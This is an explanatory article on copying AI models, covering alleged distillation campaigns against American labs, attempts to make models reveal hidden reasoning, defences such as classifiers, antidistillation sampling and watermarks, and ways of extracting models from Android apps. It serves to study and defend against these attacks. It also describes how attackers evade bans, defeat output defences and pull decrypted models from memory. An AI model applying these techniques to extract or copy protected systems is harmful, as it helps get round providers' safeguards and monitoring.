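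OpenAI made similar allegations to the US House Select Committee on China. It told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

In July the dispute shifted to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He gave no details in the statement quoted there. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president,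 Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had also copied from OpenAI.

By the end of September, OpenAI had also reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began in July, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not say whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Also in September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from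 its own customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In one of the most recent examples, Z.AI had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

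The agencies give some inconsistent details. They list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which cannot have helped to train the original R1, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, although August is also late for "mid-2025". Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI publishes under a permissive licence, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under such a licence as authorised. These problems are a reason for caution about which model supposedly contributed to which, but they don't refute the wider allegation.

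Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The claims about traffic are the best supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI can count requests on their own systems, and the two competitors independently describe similar behaviour. Who sent the requests is less certain, because the evidence for that is private. What the senders did with the answers is even less certain, because a company's logs do not record what happens on someone else's servers.

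The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that independent researchers at the University of Tübingen and other institutions looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. They gave open models the opening words of reasoning traces from closed American ones. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to the Claude model. This is better evidence about Moonshot's training than any count of accounts, but the researchers say that it "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could, for example, have learned the style from traces that others had published.

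### What the student does and does not get

A student can learn the skills that show in its teacher's outputs, such as solving maths problems, writing code and using tools. It picks up the general knowledge and command of language that the teacher gained in pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, only where the collected answers happen to contain them. A company that distils Claude therefore still needs a capable model of its own to start from. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result also depends on how many outputs the attacker can obtain and how much computing power they have.

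Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible for safeguards outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, because the model's outputs don't contain them. A student could learn refusals from the outputs, but an attacker has good reason to leave them out of the training data. OpenAI warns that even training a student on many harmless programming and security tasks may teach it skills that are also useful in cyberattacks.

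Anthropic does not report any test of how often the accused companies' models refuse harmful requests, and a company that distils another's model can still train in its own safeguards. Penligent, a security vendor, summarises experiments in which student models picked up hidden traits from a teacher model's numbers, code or reasoning, and reports that this seems to depend heavily on how closely the two models are related. These experiments do not establish whether a Chinese company's model would inherit Claude's caution.

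The largest claims are about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says China's recent advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

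The number of exchanges alone does not support the agencies' inference. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected 26 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, while pre-training a large model takes trillions. The tokens are more valuable than this comparison suggests, because a developer would use them in the later stages of training, where data sets are much smaller and good examples of reasoning or tool use are expensive to produce. At the same assumed length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, which might be enough to teach a particular skill but seems unlikely to be the core of a frontier model. However, these counts include only the traffic that Anthropic detected on its own service.

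Distillation also happens outside China. Engadget notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that regards adversarial distillation as a serious threat, says such distillation helps China to remain "an even faster follower". This is a more modest claim than the agencies' and fits the evidence better. Distillation can shorten the time it takes to catch up, but student models trained on Claude's answers depend on Anthropic to build the next Claude. To measure how much time distillation saves, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and only the accused companies could do that for the models in dispute.

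## Can a provider stop copying through queries?

A provider can make copying slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but can't prevent it while selling useful answers. Labels from the lesion classifier that are good enough for a hospital to act on are also good enough to train a student model. The provider can reduce what each answer reveals, restrict who may ask and how often, or alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them. Each of these measures makes the service somewhat worse for honest customers, and an attacker who knows about a measure can adapt to it.

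### Returning less

Rounding the scores is easy but does little to protect a simple model. Suppose the company had rounded the probabilities of its first product, the logistic regression on a mole's diameter and outline, to the nearest percent. The attacker would have received 12%, 27% and 18% instead of 11.9%, 26.9% and 18.2%. They would have calculated b = −1.99, w₁ = 1.00 and w₂ = 0.48, close to the true values of −2, 1 and 0.5. For the mole at (3, 2), this copy gives 87.6% and the original 88.1%. Rounding is a bigger obstacle to attacks that search for kinks in deeper networks.

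If the provider returns only "benign" or "malignant", an attacker usually has to send more photographs, but a dermatologist can no longer tell a 55% case from a 99% case, and that difference might decide whether the mole is removed. Customers of language models have lost other features besides log-probabilities. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the first words of the model's answer, a feature called prefilling. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) treats prefilling as a possible aid to distillers.

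For reasoning models, providers mainly withhold the reasoning trace. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences that change or withhold a model's output on three benchmarks, and compared each student with one trained on undefended output. Without the reasoning, the student's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell to 46% of the undefended level. In the other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, the student scored between 93% and 103% of that level. The attacker did nothing to counter the defences. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, so the result might differ for other pairs.

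This protection prevents customers from checking the model's reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found in *The Distillation Game* (2026) that a student model still learns something from the summaries that providers show instead, even without the reinforcement learning that Javaheri and colleagues used. They also cite work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summary and the answer.

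Attackers have also obtained the hidden reasoning itself. OpenAI's service sends it encrypted to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. In mid-2026, distillers tried to get models to write this reasoning out in plain text, which doesn't require breaking the encryption. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers succeeded with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not repeat the attacks after the three companies responded to their report.

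### Watching accounts and queries

It is hard to set a cap on queries that stops copying without also blocking legitimate customers. An attacker might want 50,000 labelled photographs, and a hospital that sends 2,000 a day for ordinary use reaches that number in 25 days. Providers therefore look at what customers send as well as how much.

In 2019, Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early detector of extraction attacks. Many attacks at the time generated their inputs by making small, regular changes to earlier ones. PRADA measured how far each new query lay from the customer's previous queries in the same class, and raised an alarm when these distances stopped following the bell curve that ordinary use produced. In their tests, it caught the attacks and raised no false alarms. But it would miss an attacker who sends ordinary photographs of moles, because the distances between them match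 those of normal use. An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it by adding filler queries or by dividing the queries among several accounts, since PRADA examines each customer separately.

Detection now depends on comparing accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic says the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

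Distillers respond by buying access from resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the pattern harder to see. Anthropic has tightened its checks on applicants to programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often used these programmes to open accounts. Honest applicants now face the same checks. OpenAI also strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, The Tribune reports. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That number gives little indication of how many distillers remain.

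It is hard for a provider to tell distillers from legitimate users without making mistakes. For example, a university group that asks a model to grade thousands of answers and explain each grade sends much the same traffic as a distiller.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI published its results on 20 November 2026, three days after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. It used six AI models as attackers, which adapted their attempts to the target's responses. OpenAI then measured how often they recovered hidden reasoning. Its post reports the result for earlier requests, and Asianet Newsable reports both results.

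| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse such requests and added classifiers that screen both requests and answers. It also tied hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to IT之家, if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. It also reports that older models with weaker protection cannot read the new models' reasoning. Developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten them, may lose reasoning that the model could have used.

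These are large reductions. If the rates applied to single requests, the 16,000 suspicious requests that OpenAI saw on two days in July would yield about 3,700 traces at 22.9% and about 140 at 0.9%. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and no outsider has repeated it. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The attackers were automated, and a determined human team might find attacks that they missed. Most importantly, the test covers only the theft of hidden reasoning. A distiller can still train on the final answers, the summaries and the record of how the model used its tools.

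On 12 October, Anthropic said, based on live traffic, that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Its measures, which resemble OpenAI's, include a two-stage classifier, faster bans (some less than two hours after a campaign began), and limits on moving reasoning between conversations, accounts and models. Customers with API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of an earlier conversation when using Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

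Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller switched to a method that Anthropic doesn't detect, the count would fall as if the distiller had given up. KultureGeek adds that distillers may have moved to other providers. Outside teams helped test the classifiers, but no independent party has audited the estimate. Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

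Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if attacks are rare, even a rate this low can block more innocent requests than attacks. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts, and the classifier catches every attempt. At a rate of 0.1% per request, it would also block about 10,000 innocent requests, ten for each attempt. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost distillers money. Clubic notes that honest customers can be charged too, and that several developers have had to adapt their software to the new restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks it blocks, so it bears some of the cost itself.

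### Answers that teach a student badly

A provider can also keep returning answers but alter them so that they are worse training data. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed this for image classifiers in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). Their method changes the probabilities so that a student's gradient descent moves its parameters in the wrong direction. For a mole with a 60% chance of being malignant, the service might return 95%. The label stays correct, but a dermatologist who relies on the percentage would think the diagnosis is more certain than it is. If the method never changes the top label, an attacker can ignore the percentages and train on the labels alone.

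Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to text. The provider runs a proxy student, a small stand-in for the attacker's student, alongside the teacher. At each step, the method estimates which next tokens would make the student worse if it trained on them, and makes the teacher more likely to choose those tokens. A setting λ controls the strength of this effect. Savani and colleagues tested the method against a student that trained on every trace equally.

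Allouah and colleagues asked what happens when the student is more selective. Their adaptive student estimates a value v for each trace, according to how much training on it would reduce the student's errors on a separate set of problems. It then gives trace i the weight

wᵢ = e^(ηvᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηvⱼ)

where η sets how selective the student is. With η = 1 and three traces of value 2, 1 and −1, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the student largely ignores the worst trace. This requires no further queries to the teacher.

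They also designed a cheaper defence, called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities for the next token with those of the proxy student:

p(token) ∝ p_teacher(token)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(token)^γ

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens and gives the better one a 90% probability, while the proxy gives it 30%. With γ = 0.65, the mixture gives it about 55%. The defence therefore weakens the teacher most where it is much better than the proxy, which is also where a student has most to learn.

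The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The passive student trains on all traces equally.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling reduced the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. It also reduced the teacher's accuracy by 5 points, so at this setting honest customers lost about as much accuracy as an adaptive distiller and waited almost three times as long for answers. On MATH, a harder set, the reduction shrank from 6 points to about 2 for the adaptive student, with a standard error of about 1. The defences keep some effect against an adaptive student, though on MATH it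 is barely distinguishable from chance.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and only maths problems, so the numbers may not carry over to a frontier model. But the adaptive student is a weak attacker because it does not choose its prompts, repeat queries or rewrite traces, all of which a real distiller could do. Allouah and colleagues therefore regard the leakage they measured as a lower bound.

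Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on the same models and found an even simpler response for the attacker, which is to delete the repetitive passages that the defended traces often contain. Doing this before training raised the student's accuracy significantly, without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. One low-value trace shown by Allouah and colleagues starts as a maths solution and then repeats the word "raiding" line after line. An honest customer would receive that text too. When an AI judge compared the two defences, it rated more traces as easy to follow under product of experts. Allouah and colleagues also tested the trace rewriting proposed by Ma and colleagues and found that it can significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning.

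Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and which features the API offers. The limits on queries and prompts differ in practice because writing thousands of good new prompts is harder than repeating a query. An attacker may therefore repeat the same prompt until the answer is usable. They warn that a defence tested only against a naive attacker could do more harm than having none, if companies and regulators rely on it and stop looking for something better.

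*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a more recent defence, which changes the style and structure of the teacher's traces. On GSM8K, paraphrasing the traces with DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, did not restore their value to a student. This is better evidence than a test against a student that makes no attempt to get around the defence. But the paper calls DIPPER a legacy attack, and a distiller could have a current language model rewrite the traces instead.

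### Proving a copy afterwards

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened, and one way is to mark the model in advance. Uchida and colleagues (2017) hid a message in a network's parameters during training. The owner can read the message with a secret key and so identify a stolen file, if they get to inspect it. This doesn't help against a student model trained on the original's answers, because the student has its own parameters.

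Adi and colleagues (2018) put the mark in the model's behaviour instead. Suppose the lesion company makes 20 trigger photographs, each with an odd coloured pattern over the mole, and tosses a coin to choose "benign" or "malignant" for each. It trains the classifier to give these labels and keeps the photographs secret. When a suspicious app appears, the company submits the 20 photographs and counts how many answers match. An unrelated model has a 50% chance of matching each coin toss, so the probability that it matches 18 or more is

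(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

The three numbers in the bracket are how many ways there are to match exactly 18, 19 and 20 photographs. Eighteen matches are strong evidence if the company tested a single app. If it tested 1,000 unrelated apps, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one reached 18 matches, so the company would need more triggers or a stricter threshold.

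Triggers are also often lost in extraction. An attacker who queries the classifier with ordinary photographs never sends a trigger, so the student doesn't learn the odd labels. *Entangled Watermarks* (Jia et al., 2021) trains the model to use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary inputs, so a student is more likely to learn both. DAWN (Szyller et al., 2021) returns wrong answers to a small fraction of queries and uses those queries as the triggers. For a lesion classifier, this would mean deliberately giving some patients the wrong result, which no medical company could justify.

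A provider can watermark text without giving wrong answers. In the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens at each step, and the model chooses the favoured ones slightly more often. Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a student trained on such text picks up a trace of this preference. The trace can be faint, so the owner may need a lot of the student's output to detect it. If half the vocabulary is favoured, chance alone would give about 5,000 favoured tokens in 10,000. A count of 5,200 is 4 standard deviations above that, which chance produces about once in 30,000 tests. The same 52% among 400 tokens is only 0.8 standard deviations above, which could easily be chance.

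Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged and relies on quirks it already has, such as its answers to inputs very close to its decision boundary. Dataset inference, introduced by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), relies on a quirk left by the training data. A model tends to place its training examples further from the decision boundary than similar examples it has never seen, and a copy partly inherits this difference. The owner compares the suspect model's behaviour on the two groups. In the 2021 experiments, 50 training examples were enough to identify a copy with more than 99% confidence. But Szyller and colleagues later showed that the method can wrongly identify a model as a copy when it was trained independently on different data of the same kind. This is a serious problem if two companies train on similar photographs of moles.

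Thieves can try to remove the evidence of copying by training the copy further, deleting some of its parameters, or distilling it into another model. Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested many watermarks for image classifiers against such attacks and concluded that none was robust in practice. For text, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a distiller can paraphrase the teacher's answers before training or, after training, counteract the preference the student picked up from the watermark, while keeping most of what the student learned.

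An owner can also cheat. The calculation with 20 photographs holds only if the company fixed the triggers and labels before it saw the suspect model. Otherwise it could try thousands of odd pictures on a competitor's app and present the 20 whose answers supported its claim. A dated cryptographic record of the triggers prevents this, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu et al., 2024) describes another way to cheat. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained on similar data, so a dishonest accuser can register them as triggers in advance, and an independently trained model will give many of the registered answers. Someone judging such a claim would have to check how the accuser made the triggers and test them on models known to be unrelated.

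## How are models taken from phones and apps?

A company that puts its model inside an app gives a copy of the model to everyone who installs the app. An attacker's chance of extracting the model depends mostly on whether the developer encrypted the file and, if so, on how much work the attacker will put into that one app.

### From the app package to the chip

On Android, the lesion company would upload its app to a store as an APK, a compressed package that holds the code, the images and usually the model. Anyone can download the APK and unpack it on an ordinary computer, without a phone. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, did this with a standard tool, apktool, and then searched the unpacked folders for files ending in .tflite, the format of TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. An attacker who did the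 same to the lesion company's app would have its model, unless the company had encrypted it.

Some apps leave the model out of the package and download it after installation. This stops an attacker who only unpacks the package, but the model still ends up in the phone's storage. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that someone with physical access or privileged software access to a device can copy the complete model from there. An attacker who installs the app on their own phone can get both kinds of access.

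To classify a photograph, the app loads the model into memory. If the file is encrypted, the app decrypts it first, because the processor needs the actual parameters for its calculations. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Nayan and colleagues consider them still too slow for practical use.

Many apps then pass the calculation to the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which also needs readable parameters. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that 797 of the 1,468 apps with on-device models in its sample used the GPU. According to Nayan and colleagues, GPUs protect their memory less well than main processors do, and attackers can reconstruct model data from a copy of a GPU's memory.

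Encryption therefore protects the model in the package and in storage, but not in memory or on the GPU while the app is using it.

### How many apps leave the file open

Sun and colleagues downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Their program, ModelXRay, unpacked each app, looked for machine-learning libraries and model files, and tested whether the files were encrypted by measuring their entropy, which is how random a file's bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost exactly 8, while most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The program counted a file as encrypted if it scored above 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

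Of the 1,468 apps with models, 602 (41%) had not encrypted them. The share was 74% on Google Play but 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, the largest of the three samples. Many Chinese apps used models bought from SenseTime, a company that sells face-recognition software, which probably explains part of the difference. More than 79% of apps using SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those using TensorFlow.

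Nayan and colleagues later ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and extracted about 16,500 models. Many were copies of the same file in different apps, and removing duplicates left about 3,000.

| Study | What it counted | Share without encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 16,500 models, including copies | 48.81% |
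| Nayan and colleagues | about 3,000 different models | 33.83% |

The 65% comes from the counts that Sun and colleagues give, 4,254 of 6,522, although their paper prints 77%.

Based on the two figures from Nayan and colleagues, a thief who collected every unencrypted file would get about a third of the different models on the market. But a model file picked from a random app has about a 50% chance of being unencrypted. The second figure is higher because unencrypted models tend to appear in more apps. By simple arithmetic, each unencrypted model appeared about eight times in the sample on average, and each encrypted one about four times.

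Nayan and colleagues call their results consistent with the earlier study, for which they cite a range of 34% to 76% across the three stores. However, that range is for the share of apps, while their own percentages are shares of models. They found a lower share of unencrypted models than the earlier study's 65%, but the two samples come from different stores, so this doesn't show that protection improved. Within their own sample, the unencrypted share rose between 2020 and 2023.

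These counts are several years old. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed research published up to December 2025, and the newest market-wide count they list is by Nayan and colleagues. *THEMIS* (2025) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) both state that most models on devices lack protection, but both cite earlier studies for this claim.

The counts also miss some models. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, which suggests that the apps download one later. Both studies searched only app packages, so they would miss a language model that comes with a phone's operating system or browser. Neither covers iPhones, whose app files are harder to access and analyse. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) is, by its own account, the first study of models in iPhone apps.

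Many developers leave their models unprotected even though decryption is fast. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that the available protection tools are too specialised. Many work only with one vendor's products, and the research tools mostly support TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models the researchers collected. Some developers also had not considered the risk. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, another had not known what harm a leak could do, and two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks.

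### Taking an encrypted model from memory

An attacker who finds an encrypted model can let the app decrypt it. Sun and colleagues built a second program, ModelXtractor, to do this on a phone they controlled. It uses Frida, a common tool for inserting code into a running app.

ModelXtractor normally waits until the app has finished with the model. When an app no longer needs a block of memory, it calls a function that releases the block for other uses, and ModelXtractor intercepts this call and copies the block first. By then the app has loaded and decrypted the whole model. There are also only a few release functions to watch, whichever encryption method the developer chose. If this fails, the program can watch the functions that load or decrypt models, or copy a large region of memory and search it.

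The program then has to recognise the model among everything else in memory. Many model formats contain identifiable words, such as "conv1" for a convolutional layer or "relu" for the ReLU function. For unknown formats, the program looks for a block of the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers usually set aside that much space for the decrypted version. Of the 15 extracted models that the paper describes in detail, 12 came from memory that the app was about to release.

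Extra layers of encryption did not help. A personal loan app encrypted each of its models and then the file containing them all, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it, but the researchers found the model by searching a copy of the app's memory. A malware detector left its model unencrypted and instead encrypted the input data, so that a thief would not know what input the model needed, but the researchers intercepted the decrypted inputs.

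Fetching the decryption key from a server also gives limited protection. Some vendors release the key only after checking that the app has a valid licence, but developers usually ship the licence unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps sharing a licence, including one used by 12 companies, which they consider a sign of illegal use. Even if the licence is well protected, a legitimate copy of the app still receives the key and decrypts the model on the attacker's phone. To stop the attacker from reading the decrypted model, the developer has to keep it in a part of the phone that the phone's owner can't access, such as a trusted execution environment.

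Sun and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on 82 apps that ModelXRay had marked as having encrypted models. They got the model to run in 29 of these and extracted it from 18. That is 22% of the 82 and 62% of the 29, although the paper gives the second figure as 66%. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites the 66% as if it applied to protected models in general, but that figure excludes the apps in which the researchers did not get the model to run. Sun and colleagues had also chosen the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, so the sample was not random.

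The 18 extractions affect far more than 18 apps, because developers often buy the same models. Sun and colleagues found the same models with the same protection in 347 apps, about 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models. One SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph, was in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts this model from one app can study how to fool all 81.

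### Using a model without understanding it

A model file alone may not be enough to run a competing service. The thief also has to know what input the model expects, for example whether the app crops the photograph and how it scales pixel brightness. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* points out that the file often lacks the label names too. A stolen lesion classifier might return 0.1 and 0.9 with nothing to show which means malignant.

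The app's own code contains the answers, and a thief can reuse that code. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this automatically. According to *THEMIS*, the tool extracts the model and uses a technique called program slicing to isolate the parts of the app needed to provide the service. For the lesion app, these might include the code that resizes a photograph, the call to the model, and the code that turns its scores into a diagnosis. The thief could then send photographs to the extracted code and read the results without learning how the model works.

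Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the tool succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). The figure counts apps whose service a thief could run, whether or not they could read the model's parameters. Code that decrypts a model for the legitimate app could also decrypt it for a thief, so a thief might reuse a model whose parameters they cannot read.

### Turning a phone model back into an ordinary one

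The most effective methods for making adversarial examples calculate how each pixel affects the model's error. Training software such as PyTorch can do this, but TensorFlow Lite only runs models forwards, from input to answer. Developers might hope that this makes a model on a phone as hard to attack as one behind an API.

Zhou and colleagues tested that idea on real apps. They searched 173,905 apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022 and obtained 244 TensorFlow Lite models. They tried to convert these to PyTorch through ONNX, a format for exchanging models between programs, but existing converters succeeded with only 16.

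One common obstacle was compression. To save space and time, many phone models store each parameter as a whole number from 0 to 255, along with a scale s and a zero point z for converting it back:

parameter = (stored number − z) × s

With z = 128 and s = 0.02, a stored 140 represents 0.02 × (140 − 128) = 0.24. The existing converters kept this formula as an extra step inside the model, which PyTorch could not handle. The researchers' tool, REOM, does the calculation once and writes the ordinary parameters into the converted model. It also replaces operations designed for phones with combinations of basic ones. For an operation it doesn't recognise, it tries known ones with similar names and checks whether they give nearly the same output on 100 random inputs.

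REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations for which it found no equivalent. The converted models behaved almost exactly like the originals. In a separate test on models with public test data, a skin-cancer classifier had 80.60% accuracy before conversion and 80.51% after.

A TensorFlow Lite file lists the model's operations and parameters, so it is relatively easy to convert. A developer can instead compile the model into machine code, the instructions a processor executes directly. REOM does not work on compiled models, but *NeuroDeX* and several earlier tools try to recover them. Among the earlier ones, Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2024 tool with a reported 99% recovery in tests on 18 models.

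### What full access adds to an attack

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the converted models helped an attacker. They used nine image classifiers from an earlier study and from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection of models. For comparison, they simulated an attacker who doesn't have the app's parameters. This attacker finds a similar public model, trains it further for the same task, and tries to fool the app with images that fool that model.

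The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that the app's model got wrong after the attacker altered them. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Size of the change | ImageNet model, using a similar model | ImageNet model, using the app's own | Skin-cancer model, using a similar model | Skin-cancer model, using the app's own |
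| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4.56% | 89.03% | 0% | 1.91% |
| 0.1 | 5.62% | 96.14% | 0.31% | 20.58% |
| 1.0 | 10.23% | 99.65% | 3.02% | 100% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 10.23% to 89.03%, applies only to the ImageNet model. It understates the advantage of having that model's parameters, because it compares changes of size 1.0 by the attacker without them to changes of size 0.01 by the attacker with them. At equal sizes, the rise is from 4.56% to 89.03% at 0.01 and from 10.23% to 99.65% at 1.0.

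It would give the wrong impression of the skin-cancer model, though, because at the smallest size that model resisted almost every attack, even when attackers had full access. The advantage of full access became clear at size 0.1 and was very large at 1.0, the largest size. At that size, attackers with full access could also make the model give a wrong label of their choice 99.88% of the time, compared with 4.15% for attackers without it.

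How well attackers do without the parameters depends on how good a substitute they find. Zhou and colleagues adapted a public model and did not try every method of training a copy on the app's answers. A high-fidelity copy might narrow the gap, but an attacker who can convert the app's own file has no reason to train one.

### What works outside the laboratory

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether published attacks work on models from real apps. Copying models from app packages worked well and yielded the 16,500 files, but taking encrypted models from memory did not. Only 27 of the different encrypted models they had collected were in formats that ModelXtractor supports. They picked 10 at random and could not extract a complete, usable model from any of them.

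Some apps did not allow the researchers to insert code, and others never ran their models during the test. Several required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would start the relevant feature. The researchers also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These failures, like the 53 apps in which Sun and colleagues never got the model to run, show that the method takes a lot of manual work and is hard to apply to thousands of apps. They do not show that the decrypted models were safe. For example, a thief interested in one bank's model could open an account there.

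Two attacks that rely on physical signals or hardware faults also failed on the real models, mostly because of limitations in the attack software. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's architecture from its memory traffic, reproduced its published results but could not process the real models because of incompatible log files. DeepSteal, which recovers parameters by causing errors in memory chips, supported only four outdated hardware architectures. A specialist might get past these problems, so the failures reflect the state of the research software more than the security of phones.

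For ordinary apps, plain copying therefore remains the main threat. An attacker only has to download the app and open it with an unpacking tool, and a program can repeat this across a whole app store. Nayan and colleagues consider even standard encryption highly effective against copying on that scale, because it forces the attacker to work on each app by hand.

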